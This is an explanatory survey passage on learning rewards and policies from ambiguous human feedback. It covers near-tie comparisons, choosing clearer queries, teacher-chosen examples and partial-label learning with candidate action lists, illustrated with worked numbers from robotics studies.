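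Li and colleagues also used vision-language models as teachers to compare images. The smallest model mislabelled 45.8% of pairs in CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its errors were mostly on similar images, and its student reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for a student whose labels were wrong equally often but at random. Two larger models made far fewer errors, but their students did worse than students trained with the same rate of random errors. The researchers ran each larger model only once, so these results don't show whether errors on similar images generally do less harm than random ones.

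### Recovering an expert from unclear pairs

Sometimes nobody has noted which comparisons were unclear. A worker who must sort recordings into "better" and "worse" will put some in the wrong pile because she cannot tell which are better. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Imitation Learning from Vague Feedback* that a student can still learn from the two piles if it knows how often recordings are misplaced.

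Their student imitates recordings directly and does not fit a reward. The recordings come from a collection in which a share α shows an expert and the rest show less skilled performers. The teacher compares two at a time. If only one shows the expert, she puts it in the better pool and the other in the worse pool. If both show the expert, or neither does, she cannot rank them and assigns one to each pool at random. The expert's share is then 2α − α² in the better pool and α² in the worse pool, or 75% and 25% when α = 0.5.

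Each pool is thus a known mixture of two unknown behaviours, and the student can solve the two equations for the expert's:

expert = [(1 + α) / (2α)] × better pool − [(1 − α) / (2α)] × worse pool

"Behaviour" here means how often each situation and action occur together, which is enough to determine the policy. The weights are 1.5 and −0.5 at α = 0.5, and 5.5 and −4.5 at α = 0.1.

For example, suppose the expert walks round a rug 90% of the time and the others 30%. At α = 0.5, people walk round it in 75% of the better pool and 45% of the worse pool, and 1.5 × 75 − 0.5 × 45 gives the expert's rate of 90%. At α = 0.1, the two pools' rates are much closer, at 41.4% and 30.6%, but 5.5 × 41.4 − 4.5 × 30.6 also gives 90%.

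The large weights make the second calculation more sensitive to errors. If by chance the better pool shows two percentage points too many walks round the rug, the estimate rises from 90% to 93% at α = 0.5, but to an impossible 101% at α = 0.1. Matching the precision at α = 0.5 would take roughly 20 times as many recordings. A mistake about α also has a larger effect. If the student overestimates α by 0.1, its estimate for the expert is 85% when the true α is 0.5 and 63% when the true α is 0.1.

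Subtracting one pool from another can also cause a network to overfit to the negative term during training. Cai and colleagues therefore rearrange the equation to remove that term. They mix the student's own behaviour with the worse pool and train the student until a second network can no longer distinguish the mixture from the better pool. However, the student's behaviour makes up only 18% of the mixture at α = 0.1, compared with 67% at α = 0.5, so its mistakes are harder to detect at the lower value.

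If α is unknown, the student can estimate it from the largest share of the better pool that could have come from the worse one. This works in principle if the expert does some things the others never do, and vice versa. With limited data, the estimate tends to be slightly too low.

Cai and colleagues tested the method, COMPILER, on four simulated robots with 100 recordings in each collection. The table gives average returns at α = 0.1, the hardest setting. For comparison, they applied the same kind of imitation learning to the better pool alone and to expert recordings alone.

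| Robot | Better pool alone | COMPILER | Expert recordings alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 862 | 923 | 1,195 |
| Hopper | 2,890 | 2,968 | 3,205 |
| Swimmer | 75 | 99 | 100 |
| Walker2d | 2,884 | 3,343 | 3,470 |

COMPILER did better than learning from the better pool alone every time, though only slightly for Hopper. For HalfCheetah it fell well short of learning from the expert, except at α = 0.5, where the two were nearly equal (1,176 and 1,179). The version that estimated α did about as well in most cases.

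T-REX, a method that learns a reward from preferences, scored −308 on HalfCheetah. This is weak evidence about reward learning in general, because Cai and colleagues trained T-REX as if everything in the better pool were preferable to everything in the worse pool. At α = 0.1, about 80% of such pairs are ties.

The researchers used a script to assemble the pools in exactly the proportions the theory predicts, and assumed that the teacher never errs on a clear pair. They also gave COMPILER slightly wrong values of α, and it kept at least 96% of its normal performance. But they tested this only at α = 0.5, where errors in α do the least harm.

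A tie button would make much of this unnecessary. The teacher in this setting knows which pairs are unclear. If she could mark them, the student could discard them and imitate the better recording from each clear pair, which always shows the expert. Clear pairs would make up 50% of the total at α = 0.5 and 18% at α = 0.1. COMPILER is mainly useful for data already collected without a tie button.

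### When errors on close pairs do little harm

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, argues that if teachers err mostly on close pairs, their errors usually will not steer the student wrong. The paper's method has no reward model. The student makes eight attempts from the same starting point, and a teacher compares how well each pair of attempts went from a given moment on. An action earns +1 for each comparison its attempt wins, −1 for each it loses and 0 for each tie, and its credit is the average of these scores.

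If the teacher gives the wrong answer with probability q, the average credit from a comparison is 1 − 2q times what a correct answer would give. A uniform error rate of 25% therefore halves the average credit from every comparison, including the obvious ones. A teacher who guesses on the closest half of the pairs and is always right about the rest also errs 25% of the time, but her answers on the clear pairs keep their full credit. Her guesses add noise but cancel out on average.

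Yu tested this on LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, with scripted teachers and ten runs per condition. The basic method scored about 262 with perfect answers. With 25% of answers wrong, it scored 258 when the errors were confined to near-ties and 70 when they were independent of the size of the difference. The score of 70 varied widely between runs (±79). Another version of the method, which learns to rank situations and allows for one attempt already being in a better position than another, scored 259 even with independent errors. The wrong answers had therefore made learning noisier without removing the information.

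Yu's argument is about the average over many answers, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with B-Pref, where the random teacher also errs mainly on close pairs but often led to poor results. Comparing eight attempts at every step takes up to about 28,700 answers per training round. A tenth as many worked almost as well, but no person could supply even that many. The students in B-Pref had a limited number of answers, so chance errors were less likely to cancel out. And because β is fixed at 1, small rewards make the random teacher unreliable even on pairs that matter.

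The argument also requires q to stay below one half. A labeller who always picks the longer of two nearly equal answers may be wrong most of the time if the longer one tends to be slightly worse. Collecting more of her labels then strengthens the wrong conclusion.

### Where small differences matter

Near-ties cannot be ignored when the student has almost nothing else to learn from. Yu also trained a lander with comparisons from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a language model that read descriptions of each attempt. The lander had to land on the left half of the pad, which the game's own reward did not require. Before training, the language model picked the left landing in 98% of the relevant pairs. In the first trial, the lander still crashed in every episode of all five runs.

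A beginner crashes almost every time, so most early comparisons were between two crashes. The descriptions left out the craft's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground, so the model could not identify a near-landing. Adding these details raised its accuracy on clearly different crashes from 74% to 78%, but its accuracy on nearly equal ones stayed at 53%. With 53% of answers right and 47% wrong, a comparison gives on average only 6% of the credit it would give if the answers were always right.

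With the better descriptions, the student learned to finish on the left in all five runs but landed only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for students given perfect comparisons. Yu attributes the gap to the near-tied failures, though the language model's errors on clearer pairs probably contributed.

Small differences can also decide whether a robot is safe. Suppose one route past a glass bowl breaks it once in 1,000 deliveries and another once in 500. Over 10,000 deliveries, the first route would break about 10 bowls and the second about 20. But if the teacher compares one delivery by each route and judges only whether the bowl broke, she will call about 99.7% of pairs equal.

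In this case, what the student learns depends largely on how it treats ties. If it discards them, about two-thirds of the remaining answers favour the safer route, which implies a difference in reward of 0.69. If it counts each tie as half a vote for each route, the implied difference is 0.002, which almost any saving in time would outweigh. If the penalty for breaking a bowl is 100 points, the true difference is 0.1. Even a model with a tie threshold would not recover this value, because the answers depend on how often the bowls break but not on how much the teacher minds. She could answer more clearly by judging how close the robot came to the bowl, since that differs between the routes even when nothing breaks.

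## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A student that chooses its own questions can avoid some unclear comparisons. However, the pair whose answer it can least predict is often one that the teacher cannot tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that is learning how fast to reach for a plate and considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. If it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a correct answer would rule out half the range, but the person cannot see the difference between the two speeds.

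### Two measures of what the student doesn't know

One common rule for choosing questions is disagreement. The student trains several reward models on the same answers, and each model i predicts a probability Pᵢ that the teacher will prefer the first segment. The student then asks about the pair for which the predictions vary most:

disagreement = average of (Pᵢ − P̄)² over all the models

P̄ is the average prediction. Mu and colleagues show with an approximate proof in *S-EPOA* that this rule favours segments with similar returns. Suppose two models misjudge the difference between two segments by one point, in opposite directions. If the true difference is 0, they predict 73% and 27%, but if it is 4, they predict 99% and 95%. The same errors cause far more disagreement about the close pair because the Bradley–Terry curve is much flatter around 4 than around 0.

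The proof assumes that a model's errors on the two clips are independent. In practice, a network gives almost identical clips almost identical scores, so its errors largely cancel and the models agree. Choosing pairs by disagreement is therefore more likely to pick clips that look different but are about equally good, which can also be hard to judge.

Another rule, volume removal, starts from a probability for every possible reward function. In the cup example, that means a probability for every value of w, the delay the teacher would accept to avoid a spill. Let p be the chance that a teacher with a given w picks the first option, and p̄ the average of p over all values of w, weighted by how likely the student considers each one. The student picks the question with the highest value of:

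volume removed = 1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)²

This reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever p̄ is 0.5. The student can achieve that by showing the teacher the same route twice, since she will then pick each copy half the time whatever her w is. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options is always among the best by this rule, although its answer carries no information. They argue that volume removal worked in earlier research only because the search usually stopped at a question that was better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

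### Subtracting the teacher's uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues recommend choosing questions by information gain instead:

information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p) over all values of w

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. The first term is the student's uncertainty about what the teacher will say, and the second is how uncertain the teacher is likely to be about her own answer. The best question is one that the student cannot predict but the teacher can answer easily.

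The table applies both rules to a student that considers a low and a high value of w equally likely. The percentages are invented.

| Question | Chance of picking the first option (low w / high w) | Volume removed | Student's uncertainty | Teacher's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same route twice | 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Two very similar routes | 55% / 45% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
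| A fast, messy route or a slow, tidy one | 95% / 5% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| A good route or a terrible one | 99% / 99% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Volume removal cannot distinguish the first three questions, while information gain clearly favours the third.

In simulations with 100 artificial users, information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in all four tasks. It also produced fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than asking random questions.

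The researchers then tested both rules on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a Fetch robot reaching past obstacles. In each task, a participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had chosen them. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and this difference was significant for the car and the tossing robot. At the end of those two tasks, they preferred the behaviour that the student had learned from the information-gain questions (p < 0.05).

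The study shows that volume removal produces questions that are unnecessarily hard for people to answer. Because it did not include random questions, it does not show how much of the benefit an engineer could get by choosing pairs at random.

The student can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. The engineer sets a penalty in bits for each question, to account for things like the teacher's time. The student subtracts this penalty from the question's information gain and stops once no remaining question has a positive score. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is the best time to stop, because later questions cannot be expected to provide more information than the best one available now.

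The rule can only avoid hard questions if the student has a good model of the teacher. Suppose two routes differ in reward by 0.4 and the teacher's β is 1, so she picks the better route 60% of the time. A student that assumes β = 10 predicts that she will pick it 98% of the time, so it will treat this as an easy question and give her answer far too much weight.

### Comparing different skills

*S-EPOA* looks for pairs that are easier to judge by comparing clips of different skills. Before asking any questions, the student practises without a task reward and learns a policy that takes a skill z as an extra input. Different values of z might make a four-legged robot crawl, spin or roll over. During this practice, the student earns:

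practice reward = log q(s | z) − log p(s)

Here q(s | z) is the estimated probability of reaching situation s with skill z, and p(s) is the overall probability of reaching s. The reward is high for situations that are common with one skill but rare overall, which encourages the student to learn distinct skills.

The student then trains a second network to estimate R(z), the total learned reward that each skill would earn. It scores a question about skills z₁ and z₂ by:

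score = (1 + |R(z₁) − R(z₂)|) × (1 + disagreement)

Mu and colleagues rescale the difference between skills and the disagreement to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with the highest possible disagreement but no difference gets a score of 2 × 1 = 2. A pair with 0.6 for each gets 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56, so the student asks about that pair.

The test of the rule used a scripted teacher that guesses whenever the full trajectories containing the two segments have returns that differ by no more than 30% of the recent average return. The table shows the share of questions the teacher could answer without guessing.

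| Task | Chosen by disagreement | Chosen by S-EPOA |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 33% | 48% |
| Walker, running | 24% | 46% |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 36% | 38% |
| Four-legged robot, running | 25% | 29% |

The improvement is large for the first two robots and small for the four-legged one. Even with S-EPOA, the teacher had to guess on more than half of the questions. One reason may be that R(z) comes from the learned reward, so early in training a large estimated difference between two skills may not be real.

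With this teacher, S-EPOA's students generally outperformed those of earlier methods, but clearer questions don't fully explain why. The practice stage improved learning even when the student chose questions by disagreement. On the four-legged robot's running task, S-EPOA also learned faster from a perfect teacher, who has no trouble with close pairs. More varied behaviour probably gave the reward model more to learn from.

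### Learning which pairs are clear

A student that learns from a fixed collection of recordings cannot practise new skills, so it has to find clear pairs among the recordings it has. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, developed a way to learn from the teacher's skipped questions which pairs she is likely to find clear. It has four steps:

1. The student asks a batch of random questions, and the teacher picks a segment or skips the question.
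2. The student trains an encoder, a network that turns each segment into a list of 16 numbers. These numbers act as coordinates, so the student can measure the distance between any two segments.
3. It measures the distance between the segments in many possible new pairs, and mostly keeps those at distances where the teacher has usually given a clear answer.
4. From the pairs that remain, it asks about those with the highest disagreement. It then retrains the encoder and the reward model, and returns to step 3.

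Two losses shape the encoder in step 2. The ambiguity loss pulls the segments of unclear pairs together and pushes those of clear pairs apart:

ambiguity loss = average distance in unclear pairs − average distance in clear pairs

The ambiguity loss ignores which segment the teacher preferred. Suppose she has answered two clear questions, and the encoder places each segment on a line. It could put both preferred segments at 0.9 and both rejected ones at 0.1. It could also reverse one pair, which would put one preferred and one rejected segment at each position. The segments in each pair are 0.8 apart either way, so the loss is the same. But in the reversed arrangement, a good segment and a bad one can have the same position, so distance is no longer a useful guide to new pairs.

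The quadrilateral loss prevents this. If the teacher preferred a to b and a′ to b′, and d is the distance between two segments, then:

quadrilateral loss = d(a, a′) + d(b, b′) − d(a, b′) − d(a′, b)

The loss is −1.6 for the first arrangement and +1.6 for the reversed one, so training favours the first. Each clear answer is also more useful because the student can combine it with any other clear answer, so a hundred of them provide 4,950 combinations.

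Step 3 uses rejection sampling: the student draws pairs at random and keeps each one with a probability that depends on its distance. Let c be the share of past questions at a given distance that the teacher found clear. For each distance, the student computes c − (1 − c), or zero if that is negative, and c / (1 − c). It rescales each quantity to add up to one over all distances, then averages the two to get the weight for keeping a pair. If c is 20% for short distances, 50% for medium ones and 80% for long ones, the weights are about 0.02, 0.10 and 0.88. The student is 37 times as likely to keep a long-distance pair as a short-distance one.

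Choosing questions only for clarity can hurt learning, though. When Mu and colleagues used only the pairs at the distances most likely to be clear, success in turning a dial fell from 77.5% to 61.3%, probably because the questions became too similar. In the hammering task, a baseline that chose questions by disagreement got clear answers to only 13% of them, compared with 50% for a similar baseline without that rule and 63% for CLARIFY. But the disagreement baseline's students succeeded 14.8% of the time, while the similar baseline's almost never did, so the few clear answers it got seem to have been valuable.

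The researchers tested all the methods with a scripted teacher that skips a question when the two segments have similar returns. The "skip rate" sets how similar the returns must be. At a skip rate of 0.7, the teacher skips if they differ by less than 70% of the return of an average segment, so the rate is not the share of questions skipped. The table shows success rates at this setting for seven robot-arm tasks, with 1,000 questions each. The reference policy learned from the same recordings using the task's true reward instead of the teacher's answers.

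| Task | Best earlier method | CLARIFY | Reference (true reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 63.4% | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| Pulling a handle | 84.0% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Opening a drawer | 64.7% | 78.6% | 98.6% |
| Sweeping an object into place | 56.0% | 59.7% | 79.4% |
| Hammering a nail | 14.3% | 28.8% | 72.0% |
| Inserting a peg | 23.8% | 23.0% | 88.4% |
| Closing a box | 7.7% | 17.5% | 94.9% |

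CLARIFY matched the reference on the dial and came close on the handle, but fell far short on the last three tasks. The recordings contain enough information to do those tasks well, since the reference policy learned from them. The student lacked a good enough reward, and asking clearer questions did not produce one. The researchers had replaced some of the original recordings with better ones because all the methods would otherwise have failed with this teacher.

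The researchers then acted as the teacher themselves for a walking robot, with 100 questions per run. Over three runs per method, CLARIFY's students reached an average return of 421, compared with 266 for the disagreement baseline. The researchers answered 63% of CLARIFY's questions, and 87% of those answers matched the true reward. They answered 53% of the baseline's questions, and 67% of those answers matched. The scripted teacher, at a skip rate of 0.5, could answer only 16% of the baseline's questions on this task. People therefore seem more willing than the script to answer close questions, even though their answers are often wrong.

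### Asking about what a demonstration left out

A student that has already seen demonstrations can focus its questions on what the demonstrations failed to show. Someone guiding a robot arm with a mug of coffee might carefully avoid a laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. A student that assumes the demonstration reflects everything the person cares about may conclude that this distance doesn't matter, and will need several answers to correct the mistake.

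Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, divide the features of a task into those the demonstrations showed well, those they left unspecified and those that are irrelevant. The student keeps what it learned about the well-shown features, discards its conclusions about the unspecified ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights close to zero. It then chooses questions with the same information-gain formula as before. Because most of its remaining uncertainty is about the unspecified features, the formula selects pairs that differ in those features.

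In simulations, this improved the reward of the chosen behaviour by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with ordinary information gain. The largest improvement in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions.

The student can also tell the teacher what it is unsure about and ask her to focus on that. Twelve people tried the method with and without these explanations, answering ten questions for each task. The corrected starting point and the explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and combining them helped more than expected from their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload, but participants did not significantly prefer having them, and some disliked being told to concentrate on one thing.

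If the cup-carrying robot asks its teacher to think only about spills, she will always choose the route with fewer of them. The robot learns that spills are bad, but not how many minutes she would give up to avoid one. In the simulations with one unspecified feature, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward then got worse as the student asked more questions. Merker and colleagues suggest asking the teacher to consider more features as the student learns, but have not tested this.

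The results with people are also a best case, because the researchers gave the student the correct list of unspecified features. In practice, the student has to work out the list from the demonstrations. If it wrongly includes a feature that the teacher showed well, it discards good information and has to ask for it again.

In the study, participants who made comparisons reported an average workload of 17.4, while a different group of 12 people who had given demonstrations by moving the arm reported 24.2. The difference was not statistically significant, and most of it came from physical effort. With physical effort excluded, the averages were 20.1 for comparisons and 22.7 for demonstrations.

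### Asking before acting

A household robot or shopping assistant can ask directly what its user wants, without showing her two behaviours. When someone says "bring me my favourite drink", it can ask which drink she means. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, analyse how much such questions help. If each question has m possible answers that divide the remaining possibilities evenly, one answer leaves a fraction 1/m of them. After k questions, the share of wrong possibilities that remain is at most:

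1 / mᵏ

Finding the right drink among 64, for example, takes six yes-or-no questions but only three four-way questions, which narrow the options to 16, then 4, then 1.

The calculation holds only if each question divides the possibilities evenly and the user answers correctly. If the assistant is 90% sure that the user wants coffee and asks "coffee or something else?", the likely answer removes only the remaining 10%. If the user misunderstands one question in ten, there is a 27% chance of at least one mistake in three answers, while the formula gives an error rate of at most 1.6%. Asking more questions of the same kind makes at least one mistake more likely. An even split is therefore useful only if the user can answer reliably, as with the two reaching speeds.

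A further assumption is that the user's preferences stay the same. An assistant that remembers she likes Coke will not ask again what "my favourite drink" means, even if she has switched to Sprite. Liang and colleagues prove that if preferences change, an assistant that never receives corrections after acting will keep making mistakes at a steady rate. One that accepts corrections can keep its mistakes to about one per change.

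The test used 40 simulated users of a household robot, played by language models with written profiles. After the users' preferences changed, an assistant that only asked questions beforehand succeeded in 35.7% of new tasks. An assistant with no memory succeeded in 44.8%, because it had no outdated information to act on. Assistants that remembered corrections succeeded in 68% to 71%, whether or not they also asked beforehand. In a shopping test with 20 users, asking only beforehand did better than having no memory (56.0% against 27.0%), but worse than also accepting corrections (70.3%). Asking beforehand also prevents some early mistakes, since an assistant that learns only from corrections has to get things wrong first.

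### Letting the teacher choose

So far the student has chosen the questions, although the teacher knows the goal. A two-way question chosen by the student can provide at most one bit of information on average, because the student has to be prepared for either answer. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) let the teacher choose the pairs as well as rank the options in each, in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, a conference paper that first appeared in August 2026.

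Suppose the student thinks that w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 16, and the teacher's true value is 14. The student's best question tests whether w is above or below 8, and either answer gives it one bit. The teacher can instead choose two routes whose ranking shows that w is above 12, which rules out three-quarters of the range and gives the student two bits. The student would not have chosen this question, because it expects only 0.81 bits from it. In simulations with error-free answers, a teacher who knew the student's exact beliefs needed about half as many rounds as a student choosing its own questions.

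A teacher who chooses the pair can also avoid options she cannot tell apart. But she needs to know the goal well enough to construct a useful example, which is harder than recognising good behaviour. The people who taught a simulated robot to do a double backflip might have struggled to choose clips that would teach it quickly.

The teacher also needs to know what the student has already learned. Mirenzi and Admoni describe a family teaching a robot to set the table. On Monday, one person teaches it where the cutlery goes, and on Thursday, another teaches it where to put the mug. When the first person returns, she may waste time teaching it about the mug. In their simulations, alternating between four teachers reduced the advantage of letting teachers choose.

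The proposed remedy is for the student to report what it has understood through an "understanding statement", a ranked pair of behaviours in the same form as the teacher's examples. The simplest version summarises the student's average belief. A more targeted version requires the student to track what the teacher thinks it knows, which psychologists call second-order theory of mind. The student then picks, from the statements that are true of its beliefs, the one that would most correct the teacher's picture of them. In one worked example, a teacher has missed a lesson worth two bits. The targeted statement makes up for all of it, while the summary makes up for only 0.68 bits.

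Mirenzi and Admoni also had 101 people take turns teaching with a simulated partner who always chose ideal examples. The student's final reward was closer to the true one with targeted statements than with summaries or no statements. When the researchers counted only the improvement from the participants' own turns, targeted statements still did better than none, but not better than summaries. People taught better when they knew what the student had learned, but the study doesn't show that tailoring the statements to them helped.

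## Learning from a list of candidate actions

When a teacher lists several actions, she may mean that only one of them is right or that all of them are. A student that misinterprets the list will be wrong about which actions are right.

Suppose a hospital robot asks where a medicine is, and a nurse who can't quite remember says "drawer 2 or drawer 3". Later the robot asks where to leave a tray, and she says "the table or the trolley", meaning either will do.

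If a robot treats two drawers as equally acceptable when only one is right, it opens the wrong one half the time, and it keeps doing so because it has no reason to look for more evidence. The opposite mistake, assuming that only one action is right when several are, is harder to notice. Suppose nurses name the table in all ten of their answers about where trays go and the trolley in eight. A robot that assumes only one place is right will conclude that the table is right and the trolley is wrong. It behaves well until the table is full, and then it has no reason to prefer the trolley to the floor.

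### Finding the one right action

Researchers call learning from the first kind of list partial-label learning. Cour, Sapp and Taskar studied it in *Learning from Partial Labels* (2011) for images and videos, where a caption may name three people without showing which face belongs to whom. *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning* (2020) likewise defines the problem as having exactly one true candidate. Choosing one of a few available actions is also a classification problem, so the same methods can train a policy to copy a teacher.

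Suppose the medicine is in drawer 3 and the robot asks eight nurses. Five say it could be in drawer 1, 2 or 3, one says 2 or 3, one says 1 or 3, and one says 3. The robot gets a penalty of one point for each drawer its guess is away from the right one, so the penalty is 1 for drawer 2 and 2 for drawer 1. *Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss* (Cabannes, Rudi and Bach, 2020) uses these penalties and proportions in an abstract example.

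The robot doesn't know which drawer is right, so it needs a way to score a guess z against a list S. If ℓ(z, y) is the cost of guessing z when y is right, two possibilities are:

average loss = [sum of ℓ(z, y) over every y in S] / [number of actions in S]

infimum loss = smallest ℓ(z, y) for any y in S

The infimum loss compares the guess only with the candidate that fits it best, so any guess on the list has zero loss. The table gives each loss averaged over the eight answers.

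| Guess | Average loss | Infimum loss |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer 1 | 1.19 | 0.38 |
| Drawer 2 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Drawer 3 | 0.81 | 0 |

A student that minimises the average loss chooses drawer 2 because it is at most one drawer away from every candidate, even though two of the nurses ruled it out. A student that scores each guess by the worst candidate would also choose drawer 2. Minimising the infimum loss instead gives drawer 3, the only drawer on every list.

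A third method gives each candidate a weight based on the student's own predictions. If p(y) is the probability the student gives to action y, then:

weight of y = p(y) / [sum of p(j) over every j in S]

The student starts with equal weights, trains on them, recalculates them from its new predictions and repeats. In the example, after training on equal weights, it gives drawer 3 a probability of 46% and each of the others 27%. The answer "2 or 3" then gives drawer 3 a weight of 63% instead of 50%. If the student fits the weights exactly each time, the probability of drawer 3 reaches 57% after the second round and 95% after the tenth.

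### When each method works

Minimising the average loss would have found drawer 3 if every wrong drawer had been penalised equally (the average loss would be 0.54 for drawer 3 and 0.73 for each of the others). It fails when some errors are penalised less than others, because it then favours a compromise, as when a robot averages two routes round a chair. Cabannes and colleagues show this with a simulated quantity whose size lies between 1 and 2 but whose sign is unknown 70% of the time. When the sign is missing, the average loss is lowest at zero, which is not a possible value.

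The infimum loss provably recovers the right answers if the situation fully determines what is right and all the lists that can occur in that situation have exactly one action in common. In tests on classification data, the two losses performed equally well when wrong labels appeared uniformly, but the infimum loss did better when the researchers added wrong labels only to examples of the most common class.

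Neural networks have another problem, because the cross-entropy loss they usually train with has no upper limit. If the list is "1 or 3" and the student gives drawer 3 a probability of 99% and drawer 1 a probability of 1%, its cross-entropy averaged over the two drawers is 2.31, compared with 0.69 for an even split. The student gets this higher loss even when drawer 3 is correct.

A bounded loss avoids this. If the loss for each candidate is 2 × [1 − p(y)], the average is 1 for both the confident student and the undecided one. The list then has no effect on how the student divides its probability between the two drawers, so other lists can determine the split. *On the Robustness of Average Losses for Partial-Label Learning* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proves that averaging bounded losses is robust under mild assumptions, while averaging unbounded ones may not be. In the paper's image-recognition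 tests, averaging a bounded loss often matched or beat the weighting method of *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning*.

### How early mistakes reinforce themselves

With three drawers, a student can calculate the infimum loss for every guess. A network can represent too many policies to check each one, so one common shortcut is to pick the candidate on each list to which the student currently assigns the highest probability, train on those choices and repeat. An early mistake can persist, because training on a wrong choice makes the student more likely to pick it again.

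Suppose the student initially gives drawer 1 a probability of 50%, drawer 2 20% and drawer 3 30%. It picks drawer 1 for the five answers that list all three drawers and for "1 or 3", and drawer 3 for the other two answers. After training on these choices, it gives drawer 1 a probability of 75%, so it makes the same choices again and never improves, even though drawer 3 is the only drawer on every list.

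An early mistake is easier to correct with weights. From the same start, one round of weighting puts drawer 3 ahead, at 43% to 39% for drawer 1, and further rounds widen the gap. But weights can also strengthen an early preference when the student has only one list. If the student gives drawer 1 a probability of 30%, drawer 2 50% and drawer 3 20%, then the answer "1 or 3" gives drawers 1 and 3 weights of 60% and 40%. The training signal for each candidate is its weight minus its present probability, which is 0.3 for drawer 1 and 0.2 for drawer 3. Drawer 1's lead over drawer 3 therefore grows, even though the nurse favoured neither. A network may then carry this preference over to similar situations.

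Lv and colleagues point out that modern methods for picking out the true label all begin much like averaging, because they need reasonable predictions before they can choose among candidates. They recommend using a bounded loss for the first few passes through the data, which they found improved the later stages. In *Disambiguation of Weak Supervision leading to Exponential Convergence rates* (Cabannes, Bach and Rudi, 2021), the student instead chooses labels so that similar situations get similar labels. That search can also get stuck before it finds the best labels.

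### How many lists are enough

A wrong action remains a candidate only if it appears on every list with the right one. If it appears on half the lists, independently each time, the chance that it appears on all of five lists is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. With ten such wrong actions, the chance that at least one remains is about 27%. A wrong action that appears 90% of the time has a 59% chance of remaining after five lists, and it takes 29 lists to bring this below 5%. If it always appears with the right action, the learner can never rule it out from the lists alone.

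The ambiguity degree, γ, is the highest probability that any particular wrong action appears on the list with the right one in any situation. Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, credit the idea to Cour and colleagues. When γ is below one, every mistaken prediction has a probability of at least 1 − γ of being absent from the list, which lets the student detect the mistake.

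Liu and Dietterich prove that a student can then learn to any desired accuracy by choosing a policy whose predictions fall outside the lists as rarely as possible. Leaving aside terms that grow slowly, the number of lists that guarantees an error rate below ε is proportional to:

1 / (θ × ε), where θ = ln[2 / (1 + γ)]

This is about 2.4 times as many examples at γ = 0.5 as with exact labels (γ = 0), 14 times as many at 0.9 and 138 times at 0.99. The guarantee requires that the right action is always on the list, that the examples are independent, and that at least one policy the student can learn makes no errors. The range of policies the student can learn must also be limited in a technical sense.

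The method of Cabannes, Bach and Rudi can pool the lists from the k situations most similar to the present one, so a student doesn't need many lists for exactly the same situation. Part of its error bound is proportional to the number of possible actions times γᵏ, as in the survival calculation above. Pooling works if the right action is the same in all those situations, so it is risky near a boundary where a small change in the situation changes the right action.

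An ambiguity degree of one doesn't always prevent learning. Suppose nurses on one ward always mention drawer 2 along with drawer 3, but nurses on another ward sometimes leave out drawer 2. If the student can only learn policies that treat the two wards alike, the second ward's lists rule out drawer 2 for both. In general, the student fails only if it can learn a policy that makes mistakes but always stays within the lists.

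### Where the lists come from

Javanmardi, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Partially Labeled Data*, note that any proof that this kind of learning works needs assumptions about how exact answers turn into lists. *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* (2020) gives an explicit model. With k possible actions, there are 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 lists that include the right action but not every action, and the model treats each of them as equally likely:

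P(list | right action) = 1 / (2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1) if the right action is on the list, and 0 otherwise

A computer could produce such data by proposing random lists, asking the teacher whether each includes the right action, and keeping the half for which she says yes. Each wrong drawer would appear on a third of the kept lists if there were three drawers, and on just under half if there were ten, so the ambiguity degree is moderate.

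From this model, the paper derives the same weights as in the drawer example and proves that the learned classifier approaches the best available one as the amount of data grows. The formula for the weights needs the true probability that each candidate is right, which is unknown, so in practice the algorithm uses the student's own predictions. The proof does not guarantee that those predictions will recover from an early mistake.

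People's lists are unlikely to follow the model closely, because it assumes that a list depends only on the right action, not on the situation. A nurse is more likely to confuse two neighbouring drawers than two distant ones, or to give a longer list when she is tired. Lv and colleagues therefore also analyse lists in which some wrong labels appear more often than others. For example, "salmon" is more likely to appear beside another fish than beside "spacecraft".

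### When the right action is missing

All three methods can go wrong if the teacher leaves the right action off her list. A student that rules out any action missing from a list would be the most fragile. If each nurse independently omits the right drawer 10% of the time, that student has a 41% chance of ruling it out within five answers.

A student that picks the drawer named most often is safer, but can still fail. If drawer 3 is right and appears on 90% of the lists while drawer 2 appears on 95%, the student picks drawer 2, and more lists make that choice more certain. The weighting method also trains on wrong actions whenever the right one is missing from the list, because it gives no weight to actions outside the list.

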